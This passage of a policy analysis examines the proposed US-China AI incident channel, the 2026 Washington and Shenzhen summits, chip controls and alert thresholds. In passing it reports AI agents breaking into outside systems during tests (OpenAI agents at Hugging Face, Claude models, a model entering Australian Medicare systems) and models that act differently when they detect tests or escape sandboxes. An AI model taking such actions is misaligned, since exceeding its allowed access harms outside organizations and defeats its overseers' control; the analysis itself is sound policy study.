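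In this case Beijing would have learned little from the message, because OpenAI had published the main facts a day earlier. The channel would matter more if a company wanted to keep quiet, or if the victim were Chinese. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have seen an attack coming from American servers while Washington knew nothing about it. A rule that applies only once the developer knows would not have helped during those nine days. The victim's government would also need to be able to send questions through the channel, and the other government would need a deadline for looking into them.

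Under the hypothetical deadlines, a rival government would have learned of the Anthropic incidents before the victims did. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on Thursday 23 July, identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organizations on Monday 27 July. The American message would have reached Beijing by Sunday 26 July. A workable procedure would have to require companies to warn victims first, and both governments to have staff on duty at weekends.

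### How the threshold changes the number of alerts

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. The table below assumes that laboratories in both countries together carry out 10 million such runs a year with the same incident rate. Its figures are illustrative, and every assumption in the middle column except the incident rate is invented.

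| What triggers an alert | Assumption | Alerts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any near miss | 20 near misses for each real intrusion | About 4,255 |
| Any real intrusion into an outside system | 3 for every 141,006 runs | About 213 |
| An intrusion that reaches the other country | 1 in 10 real intrusions | About 21 |
| An intrusion that needs an urgent large-scale response | 1 in 100 real intrusions | About 2 |

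The lowest threshold would produce about 82 alerts a week, twice the traffic that Washington and Moscow handled under New START, and each alert would take far more work to understand than a missile notice. The highest threshold would produce two a year, too few to keep the staff in practice without routine test messages. The real rate could be much lower, because Anthropic blamed its three incidents on badly configured test environments, which a laboratory can fix. It could also be much higher, because newer models may be better at escaping such environments.

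Reports of near misses are the most useful for prevention. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Near misses probably fit better in the routine exchange of information, where officials could discuss them in batches every few months. The emergency line could then be reserved for intrusions that reach, or might reach, the other country. The NIST workshop paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes continuous sharing from formal reports to a government.

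### Where the channel could fail

Monitoring software produces false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, the 10 million runs in the example would yield about 10,000 false alarms alongside 213 real intrusions, so about 98% of alarms would be false. People at the laboratory therefore have to confirm an alarm before it goes to a foreign government, which takes time. A government that receives several mistaken alerts will start to read them slowly, or may suspect that the sender is testing how it reacts.

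Each accurate alert also reveals sensitive information. A warning about a flaw in widely used software helps the receiving country's hackers find it, and a question about a power company's network shows that someone is watching it. Leaving out methods reduces the danger but makes the message harder to act on. The two governments could agree to describe a flaw only once a fix exists, although a fast-moving incident might not leave time for one.

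Communication can fail on either the sending or the receiving side. OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after Hugging Face had contained the break-in and someone had alerted the FBI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), and a government cannot report an incident that the company has not detected. Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. Chinese officials who receive a report may wait for the party leadership to settle its position, which "may take days if not longer", according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne. A simple acknowledgement that Beijing had approved in advance would avoid part of this delay. But a full reply within three days might not be possible in a serious crisis, when it would matter most.

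Assigning blame would be the hardest problem. DefenseScoop (2024) describes a Track 2 exercise in which an AI-guided weapon killed a pilot from another country because its algorithm malfunctioned. The participants quickly recognized that, with relations as tense as those between the United States and China, neither side would believe the other's claim that it was an accident. Elmgren and Koh keep blame out of their channel, but a government that receives a message will still judge who is at fault, and a spy agency caught breaking into a network would have reason to blame a runaway AI. An honest government could prove its case with detailed technical records, but those are the records it would most want to protect. If it had a history of reporting small, embarrassing incidents, the other side would have some reason to believe its explanation of a large one.

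### What the other deliverables would show and reveal

Experts have proposed several other outcomes for the talks. The ones that outsiders could verify most easily may not be the ones that would reduce risk the most.

| Deliverable | What outsiders could check | What each side would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A published procedure, named offices and test calls, but seldom the messages | Failures at its own companies, and some of its ability to detect them |
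| Shared definitions | The published text, and whether later laws and standards use it | Very little |
| Exchange of testing methods | Meetings, joint papers and whether companies publish test results | What it knows how to measure, and perhaps which abilities worry it |
| Protocol on non-state access | Company rules and release decisions, but not thefts that nobody reports | How well its laboratories protect their models |
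| Limits verified through chips | Declared data centers and, if the two sides allow it, inspectors' findings | Its stock of chips, where they are and how it uses them |

Shared definitions would require the least from either side, and the other items depend on them. Officials can already use the experts' glossary from the Brookings-Tsinghua talks as a draft.

Exchanging testing methods could improve safety directly, but some tests reveal how to build the ability they measure. For example, the questions and marking scheme of a test for whether a model can design a new pathogen could point towards the answer. Sheehan would weigh the benefits and risks of each exchange, and would share a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. If the details of a test seemed too risky to share, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing instead. China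 Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings event in October he suggested discussing how to test models that behave differently once they recognize a test, and how to build sandboxes (isolated test environments) that will contain them. American laboratories clearly needed such sandboxes after July.

The Center for American Progress would go further and have both countries publish their latest research on aligning and controlling AI. It argues that the United States would gain even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might build the methods into models that people everywhere download. This argument is persuasive for methods that keep a model within its instructions, but weaker for the many that also make a model more useful. Researchers from rival companies can at least work on the same text, since the participants in the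 Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Lab. Outsiders could also count how many companies publish safety test results. Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported any such results alongside a release in the past year.

The protocol on non-state access was Bessent's own aim in May. It would affect the two countries' companies differently, even though neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have powerful models. The leading American developers mostly keep their models on their own servers and can refuse a customer. Most Chinese developers let anyone download theirs, and nobody can recall a model after that. A strict protocol would therefore require China to change its whole approach to releasing AI, and Brookings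 warns that Beijing would see such pressure as a way to hold back its industry. A narrower version could cover the theft of unreleased models, which threatens both sides equally.

### Could chips take the place of tonnage?

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the battleship tonnage that naval treaties limited. Training a frontier model requires many thousands of advanced chips running together for weeks or months. The amount of computation is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they spend working. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second, and do useful work 40% of the time, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A government with 1,000 such chips hidden would need 900 days to match that. If inspectors could find the large clusters, they could therefore limit the largest training runs without reading any code. Each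 government would declare its data centers, inspectors would check the declarations using sales records, electricity use and site visits, and the operators would account for the chips' working time.

A declaration of this kind would also reveal how many chips China had obtained despite American controls. McGuire's list of routes includes direct purchases, remote cloud access and smuggling through third countries. Beijing would have a strong motive to leave those chips out, and Washington would be tempted to use an honest count as evidence for new sanctions.

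The level of the limit would be just as contentious, because each government has little reason to sign a version that favors the other. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. An equal limit would therefore constrain the Americans long before it affected the Chinese, while a limit proportional to what each country has now would make the American lead permanent.

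Computation is also a poor measure of danger. OpenAI describes the model that mainly drove the July break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public, so a limit on the size of training runs would not have distinguished between them. The internal model differed in its training and safeguards, which inspectors could not see by counting chips. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed ceiling would allow more dangerous models each year.

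R Street is therefore right that AI has no true equivalent of tonnage, although chips come closer than its argument suggests. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, citing the two sides' different views of the risks and the lack of data for such negotiations. Engineers from both countries could still study how to count chips and confirm how they are used without exposing the work the chips do. That research would not require either government to accept a limit, and without it, later negotiators could not offer a limit that the other side could check.

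## The Washington summit of September 2026

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. At the end of the visit the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Their officials had prepared both in New York the weekend before.

### The session in New York

On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng for the eighth round of trade talks, which included a discussion of AI. Four days later, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong called that discussion the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", the formal name for the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was counting from when AI was added to the trade talks, so it did not include the 2024 Geneva meeting.

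AI was one of several topics in the round. The spokesman also listed earlier trade agreements that officials still had to carry out, reciprocal tariff cuts, the new trade and investment boards, and an extension of the arrangements reached in Kuala Lumpur in 2025. He did not say how long the AI discussion lasted, what it covered or who took part. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Diplomats often use "candid" when they have disagreed, but the phrase described the consultations as a whole, so it does not show how the AI discussion went.

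According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. Beijing's reply is not public, but China had accepted some kind of channel by the end of that week.

The wording changed from an alert system to a "communication channel" in the published texts. An alert system suggests that each government will warn the other when something goes wrong, whereas a channel only gives it a way to do so. China may have asked for the softer term, or the drafters may have chosen a familiar one.

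It is also unclear whether anyone who tests or regulates AI models attended. Bessent, Greer and He are all trade or finance officials. Without specialists, they could have agreed that a channel should exist but would have struggled to decide what should trigger a message. The clause that the two governments published later that week does not specify a trigger, but this is only weak evidence that no specialists attended.

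### The two texts side by side

The White House published its account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of eight points on Saturday. The comparison below also draws on the Associated Press report carried by ABC News and on Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

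| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | The two countries "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
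| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Board of Trade | In operation since that week | The presidents endorse it and order officials to carry out the trade outcomes |
| Goods | Chinese purchases of American coal; continuing work on rare earth supplies | Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods; nothing on coal or rare earths |
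| Drugs | Welcomes Chinese controls on two more fentanyl ingredients; notes arrests | Notes joint cases and dozens of arrests |
| Iran | No nuclear weapons, and no tolls on international waterways | The same |
| Taiwan | Absent | Absent from the list, but present in the foreign ministry's readout |

The difference between "by" and "in" November matters little in practice. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen that month at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, so officials on both sides were preparing for the same few weeks. The timing does affect the durability test, which gives less weight to a session held close to a summit.

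CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump himself made a weaker claim, writing on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, so Beijing evidently did not think it had agreed to rename the technology in its own documents.

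Trump uses the two terms for the same thing, and for now the difference is mostly branding. It could cause trouble later if the governments never define what the channel covers. Specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An American official who did not want to report an accident with an ordinary commercial model could therefore argue that it was not an "SI incident", even though the Chinese text would plainly include it. A sentence in a written procedure stating that the two terms mean the same thing would remove the problem.

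Third, the American text describes the dialogue as already established, while in the Chinese text the two sides agree to create it. However, both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it the next round, so the two governments seem to count the New York session as the first. Neither AI clause settles whether the dialogue will stay within the trade talks.

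The two texts agree closely on the incident channel, but the commitment is modest. Both governments "agreed to establish" it without setting a date, so officials could spend a year discussing it without breaking either version of the promise. The dialogue at least had a month by which outsiders could judge it.

The Chinese list also treats trade and AI differently. In the trade item, the presidents endorse what their negotiators achieved and "give instructions that they be implemented". In the AI item, "the two sides agree", but no one gives instructions. A Chinese ministry deciding whether to spare staff for AI talks could find an instruction more useful than a statement of agreement. The drafters may not have intended this contrast, since the AI session took place within the trade consultations that the presidents endorsed.

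China's foreign ministry raised Taiwan in its readout of the talks, according to Focus Taiwan, but left it out of the eight-point list. The ministry seems to have reserved the list for matters that Washington would also accept and used the readout for its own positions. If so, the AI clause is in the more carefully negotiated of the two Chinese documents, which is a better sign than its position as the seventh of eight points.

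### The military memorandum

The Chinese list adds, after its eight numbered points, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) also described an agreement to sign the memorandum. ABC News reported that both governments had agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but attributed the plan for a memorandum to the Chinese foreign ministry.

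The September announcements do not record a signature, and it is unclear whether the militaries have signed the memorandum since. The American government would not necessarily disclose a signing, because American disclosure law exempts non-binding defence arrangements. But the text of the 2015 annex on crisis communication became public, so the text of a new memorandum probably would too.

It is also uncertain how much another memorandum would add. The militaries already had a telephone link and the 2015 annex when China declined US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin's call about the balloon in 2023. A new text would be an advance if it obliged each side to answer within a fixed time, but not if it only repeated that communication is desirable.

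Xi's attitude may matter more than the text. During the visit he called for regular military dialogue to prevent crises, according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). Chinese officers need political permission to hold such talks, so Xi's public endorsement helps protect officers who take part, though he can withdraw it.

The military memorandum and the AI incident channel address different problems. When two warships collide, both navies know at once. Each government owns its ship and commands the crew, and the urgent question is whether the collision was deliberate. When a private company's AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the company and its government may both be unaware of it at first, as in the Hugging Face case. Once the company knows, it may hesitate to tell officials for fear of lawsuits or losing customers.

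A military hotline depends mainly on officers who are willing and authorized to answer. An AI incident channel also depends on companies that report promptly to their own governments, and on officials who understand the reports well enough to pass them on.

Some incidents could be reported on either line. Suppose an American company's AI agent got into the computers that schedule fuel deliveries for a Chinese naval base. Chinese officers might call the Pentagon, where the intrusion would look like a possible attack, while the officials who could identify the company waited for a message on the AI channel. The two governments have not published a rule for such cases. The simplest rule would have the office that receives the first message alert the other office in its own capital.

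### What the presidents said about AI

Xi told Trump on Thursday 24 September that the two sides could continue AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. In the same remark he suggested exchanging views on "risks and benefits". That phrase appeared in both governments' texts a day or two later, so negotiators had probably settled the clause before the presidents discussed it.

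The clause did not mention misuse, although preventing it had been Bessent's aim in May and Xi was now using similar language. The mandate to discuss risks and benefits is broad enough to cover misuse and almost any other subject.

Chinese state media also reported that Xi told Trump that AI must remain under human control, according to ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026). This principle is easy to support because it does not specify which systems need a human in charge or what that person must be able to stop. The 2024 Lima statement was firmer because it was narrower, naming the decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI clauses of September 2026 do not mention human control.

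According to ABC News, Trump was more interested in the name of the technology than in its dangers. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and regarded the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken a law, so they would not usually hear of a laboratory accident that broke no law, or hear of it quickly enough to warn another country.

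This position is compatible with the incident channel, which requires no new rules for American companies, but it limits what information the channel could carry. If developers have no duty to tell the government about an accident, officials in Washington can pass on only what companies volunteer, victims report or intelligence agencies discover. Beijing could receive a prompt warning about one company's model and none about a similar accident at a competitor.

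Both governments had also distrusted the public alarm about AI before the visit, each suspecting that it was a trick to slow its own AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that tighter regulation of frontier AI would require cooperation between the United States and China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump called fears that AI threatened human survival a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. An incident channel was one of the few measures the two governments could agree on despite this suspicion, because it would not slow either country down.

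The two governments described the dialogue differently after Xi went home. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, stressed its limits. In a post quoted by Stan, he wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He objected to worldwide rules, so his position is compatible with a two-country dialogue that has no power to make rules. But an American official who later proposed a binding duty to report incidents would have to explain to colleagues how it differed from what Kratsios had rejected.

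### How much did the summit achieve?

Greer, a member of the American delegation, gave some support to the low estimate of the AI results. Mills quoted him as saying there were "no specific new AI developments" from the presidents' meeting. This is a secondary account, and it is unclear on what occasion Greer spoke, so the remark deserves less weight than the published texts, though it fits them reasonably well. If Bessent and He had worked out the dialogue and the channel beforehand, the presidents only had to approve them, and Greer could truthfully say their meeting had added nothing. Greer may also have spoken before the White House released its fact sheet late that night.

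*Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (Holland and Brunnstrom, 2026) also described three days of personal diplomacy without big public breakthroughs. A few hours before the fact sheet appeared, ABC News wrote that any tangible political, economic or security victories were "so far shrouded in mystery". Trump had by then offered little beyond a promise that farmers would be happy.

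The texts addressed part of that criticism. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credited the meeting with advancing the trade and investment mechanisms and launching the AI dialogue, but said it left difficult questions unresolved, from Taiwan to technology competition. Disputes over either Taiwan or technology could end the AI talks. China has suspended other channels over Taiwan twice since 2022, and chip controls were its main complaint in Geneva.

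Wang Zichen, the Beijing analyst who took a more hopeful view, judged the summit by a different standard. He accepted that the leaders' personal diplomacy was important, but looked for signs that officials below them would keep working together. The Associated Press likewise reported that some experts valued the new working groups because they could stop problems from escalating. The US-Soviet naval reviews showed that continued work between officials is a sensible standard.

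Wang's argument is strongest for trade, where the White House could report that the Board of Trade had started work that week. It is weaker for the military talks, because American and Chinese officers have had working-level meetings since 1998 and Beijing has repeatedly cancelled them. The AI talks did not yet have a working level to assess. The only session so far had been led by a cabinet secretary and a vice premier, and neither government had named the officials to do the work between such meetings.

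The trade agreement gave the AI talks some short-term protection. The presidents extended the trade truce by two months, according to ABC News, so it would no longer expire in the same month as the next AI exchange. But the officials who handle both subjects would have to negotiate another extension soon afterwards.

### The texts under the durability test

By 26 September the new arrangement, unlike the May summit, had met the first standard of the durability test. Both governments had published the same two commitments in nearly the same words. The differences over the name and the month do not change what either promised to do.

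The summit did not meet the second or third standard, because the AI clauses do not name an office and there is no published procedure. The fourth standard requires working meetings on agreed dates without the leaders. The presidents did not attend the New York session, but it came before the commitment and served to prepare for their summit, so the first test of this standard was the exchange due in November. Officials still had to set up the channel before anyone could use it in an incident.

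The sixth standard, surviving a change of leader or resuming after a suspension, is harder to judge. American and Chinese officials were discussing AI again after a gap of more than two years, which is a kind of resumption. But both texts describe the dialogue as newly established and don't mention Geneva. Different officials were now discussing AI as part of a different ministry's talks, and the earlier arrangement had not resumed.

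Two older agreements show how much a government can write down at the start if it wants to.

| | US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | US-China cyber agreement, 2015 | US-China AI clauses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Each government designates an agency to run its end | Two US cabinet members and a Chinese official of ministerial rank | Blank |
| What justifies a message | An emergency, left undefined | Malicious cyber activity, or problems in handling a request for help | An "incident", left undefined |
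| Duty to act | Deliver messages promptly to the head of government | Respond promptly to requests for information and help | Blank |
| Schedule | In force on signature | First meeting by the end of 2015, then two a year | One exchange in or by November; no date for the channel |

Berkowitz noted that some people had compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That hotline could do without a threshold because only heads of government used it. The comparison would hold if only Trump and Xi, or perhaps Bessent and He, used the AI channel, since they can decide for themselves what is serious. Duty officers would need a threshold to judge whether an intrusion into one company's servers was serious enough to contact a counterpart, so the comparison fails if they are the users. The clause does not make clear who would use the channel, so the importance of the missing threshold is unclear.

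Staffing may be the hardest detail to settle because, as the Asia Society had described, responsibilities are divided within both governments. Washington would have to choose between the Treasury and the agencies that understand AI models, or involve both, and Beijing faced a similar choice.

The AI channel's lack of a duty to reply is a simpler problem, but the unanswered calls of 2001 and 2023 suggest that it is the more dangerous one. Even a duty to acknowledge a message within a few hours, without commenting on its content, would be an improvement on the defence telephone link, which has had no such requirement.

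Officials can settle the missing details later, but the 2015 cyber hotline had fewer details missing at the start and still took more than fourteen months to open. At the same pace, the AI channel would open in December 2027.

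## Trade restrictions, the Shenzhen summit and the talks in December 2026

The Washington texts left nearly every practical detail to a further exchange due in November 2026. Over the next ten weeks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained what the United States wanted from that exchange, the Commerce Department tightened controls on AI chips, and Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. In early December there was still no public record that the exchange had taken place or that the incident channel had opened.

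### Plans for the November round

The September clauses were short partly because the negotiators had little time. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints a 2 October article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. People involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

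Yuyuan Tantian suggested that officials would first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The account also called for more countries to have a say. These proposals cover most of what the September texts left open, though they aren't an official agenda. Washington would probably resist the last two points, since Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had just warned against any drift towards global governance.

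American specialists had more modest hopes. At the Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. China Daily reported that Matt Sheehan wanted the November round to turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue". He and Chan also hoped for some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. Chan thought both results were feasible.

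It was not clear which Chinese ministry would arrange the round. On 28 September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue the AI dialogue, which he described as part of building a relationship of "strategic stability" with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Ten days later a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Guo's colleague Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department and did not name one, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

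The department was probably one of those under Vice Premier He Lifeng. A CCTV report, carried by Wallstreetcn as *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, describes He and Bessent as the lead officials for the AI discussion in New York and says the two sides would stay in touch about further work through the trade consultations. The dialogue had these two leads but no known office that would answer messages at night.

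### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, eight days before the APEC summit opened in Shenzhen. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

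Testing before release was new to the public agenda, since the September texts mention only "risks and benefits". It is also the subject on which the two countries' specialists could learn most from each other. But Bessent was describing American expectations, and EconoTimes noted that China's public summary listed none of these areas of work. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In Phoenix TV's account, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful handling of differences, but did not take up Bessent's proposals.

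According to EconoTimes, Bessent said the channel would let either government swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That would cover a government whose company had lost control of a system, but not obviously one that sees an attack on its networks and wants to ask whose system is responsible. Hugging Face was in a similar position that July.

A week after the speech, officials had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

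An incident disclosed by OpenAI shows how hard the word "serious" would be to apply. The company said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American model had entered a foreign government's computers, but the government was Australia's and the harm seems to have been small. There is no public guidance on whether a duty officer in Washington should inform Beijing of such an incident.

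### New restrictions before the summit

On 6 November, four days before the speech, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer held a video call with He Lifeng. The Chinese side expressed "serious concern over recent U.S. economic and trade restrictions", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Xinhua's account does not specify the restrictions or mention AI, although both leaders of the AI talks were on the call.

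Ten days later, on Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department went further and took steps to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese organizations can rent computing power. Older export controls dealt mainly with shipments, but a Chinese company that rents time on chips in Malaysia, for example, imports nothing, because its engineers use the chips over the internet. The new measures are meant to close that route.

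AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says Bessent confirmed after the summit that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. If so, limits on rented chips may hurt Chinese developers more than limits on purchases. US pressure continued after the summit. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) appeared on 24 November alongside news that Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

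Washington had held off on blacklisting Chinese companies in the summer to avoid a confrontation. It probably changed course partly because China was catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, estimated in early October that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with about 9% in May. A smaller gap strengthens the argument in Washington for tighter controls. It also strengthens the argument for talking to China about safety, because more of the dangerous systems will be Chinese.

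In a CNBC television interview on 20 November, Bessent defended the new understanding with China on military AI, but also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. In Reuters' account he did not identify a model or an attack. The accusation may well be true without involving the Chinese government, because anyone can download many Chinese models and use them for hacking. An incident channel could help the two governments sort out such cases, but if American officials mostly raise them on television, Beijing will have little reason to think that Washington wants the channel for that purpose.

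### Trump's changing position

Officials on both sides could not rely much on Trump's statements. In May he wanted some guardrails on AI, but by September he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

On 19 November, after meeting Xi, Trump told NBC that it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the APEC leaders that he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

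The two statements are compatible if "minimum guardrails" means a few understandings with China, such as the incident channel and an exchange of testing methods, that impose nothing on American companies. But an American official who wanted companies to report accidents could not know whether the president would regard such reporting as a guardrail or as regulation.

### How a chip dispute could stop the safety talks

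The most ordinary way a new trade restriction could disrupt the AI talks is by crowding them off the agenda. Bessent and He lead both sets of talks, so their next call would be about the restriction, and AI could be dropped without either side deciding to suspend anything. China could also refuse to set a date for the AI talks, as it did with several kinds of contact after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. That would be much less risky for China than new limits on rare earths, which could end the trade truce.

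Chip controls can also make the talks less informative. Suppose Chinese specialists explain how they measure a model's hacking ability and which of their models score highest. If the Commerce Department then blacklists the developer of one of those models, the specialists will suspect that the department used information from the safety talks to choose its target. They may be wrong, but they will probably say less at the next meeting. The suspicion would be hard to remove because the department includes both the export-control office and CAISI's model testers.

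Bessent could not promise He that no such measure was coming, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is responsible for the chip rules. As Treasury secretary, Bessent can lead a dialogue about AI but can't stop the rest of the government from disrupting it. Bessent had spoken publicly of differences between Treasury and Commerce over the rules, but after the summit he played them down, telling CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

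Washington announced the chip measures three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, timing that Xiao of Tsinghua University had urged both governments to avoid. The presidents met anyway, on 19 November, which is fair evidence that neither was looking for a reason to break off relations. This was an improvement on 2022 and 2023, when Beijing responded to American actions by cancelling meetings or leaving calls unanswered.

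The Shenzhen summit is weaker evidence about the AI talks. Xi was hosting leaders from around the Pacific, and a quarrel with the most important guest would have spoiled the event. A president who wants a trade deal will also tolerate a good deal of friction to get one. Officials arranging a technical meeting on AI have no such protection, and there is no record of their meeting.

### Shenzhen, according to each side

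The Shenzhen meeting was the third between Trump and Xi in 2026. It produced no joint text on AI, and its results are known only from three accounts that overlap little.

Trump's account was the vaguest. He told NBC that he and Xi had both taken a strong interest in super intelligence but "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum guardrails. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that he also spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

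In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as a call by Xi, not an agreement between the two presidents. It reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship of "strategic stability", a written document that could eventually include the AI channel.

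Bessent gave the third account on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let the technology act on its own in major military actions. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

No Chinese text appears to confirm the agreement on human control of military SI. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military uses of AI. Xi's phrase about human control could be taken to include them, but he had said the same thing in Washington two months earlier, as reported in the headline of Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, and nobody then described it as a military agreement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, so the American government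 had not published it either.

China's silence is not a denial. Xi may have agreed with a remark by Trump that Chinese officials did not think worth recording, or the officials may have wanted to avoid a promise that China's armed forces had not studied. Bessent may also have made a general exchange sound more definite than it was. The presidents probably did discuss the subject, since Bessent had been close to the talks and had no obvious reason to invent the point, but it is much less certain that they agreed on anything.

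### A wider promise than Lima, with less behind it

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi went well beyond that in Shenzhen.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026, according to Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Major military actions of any kind |
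| Role of humans | "Control" | To be "involved" |
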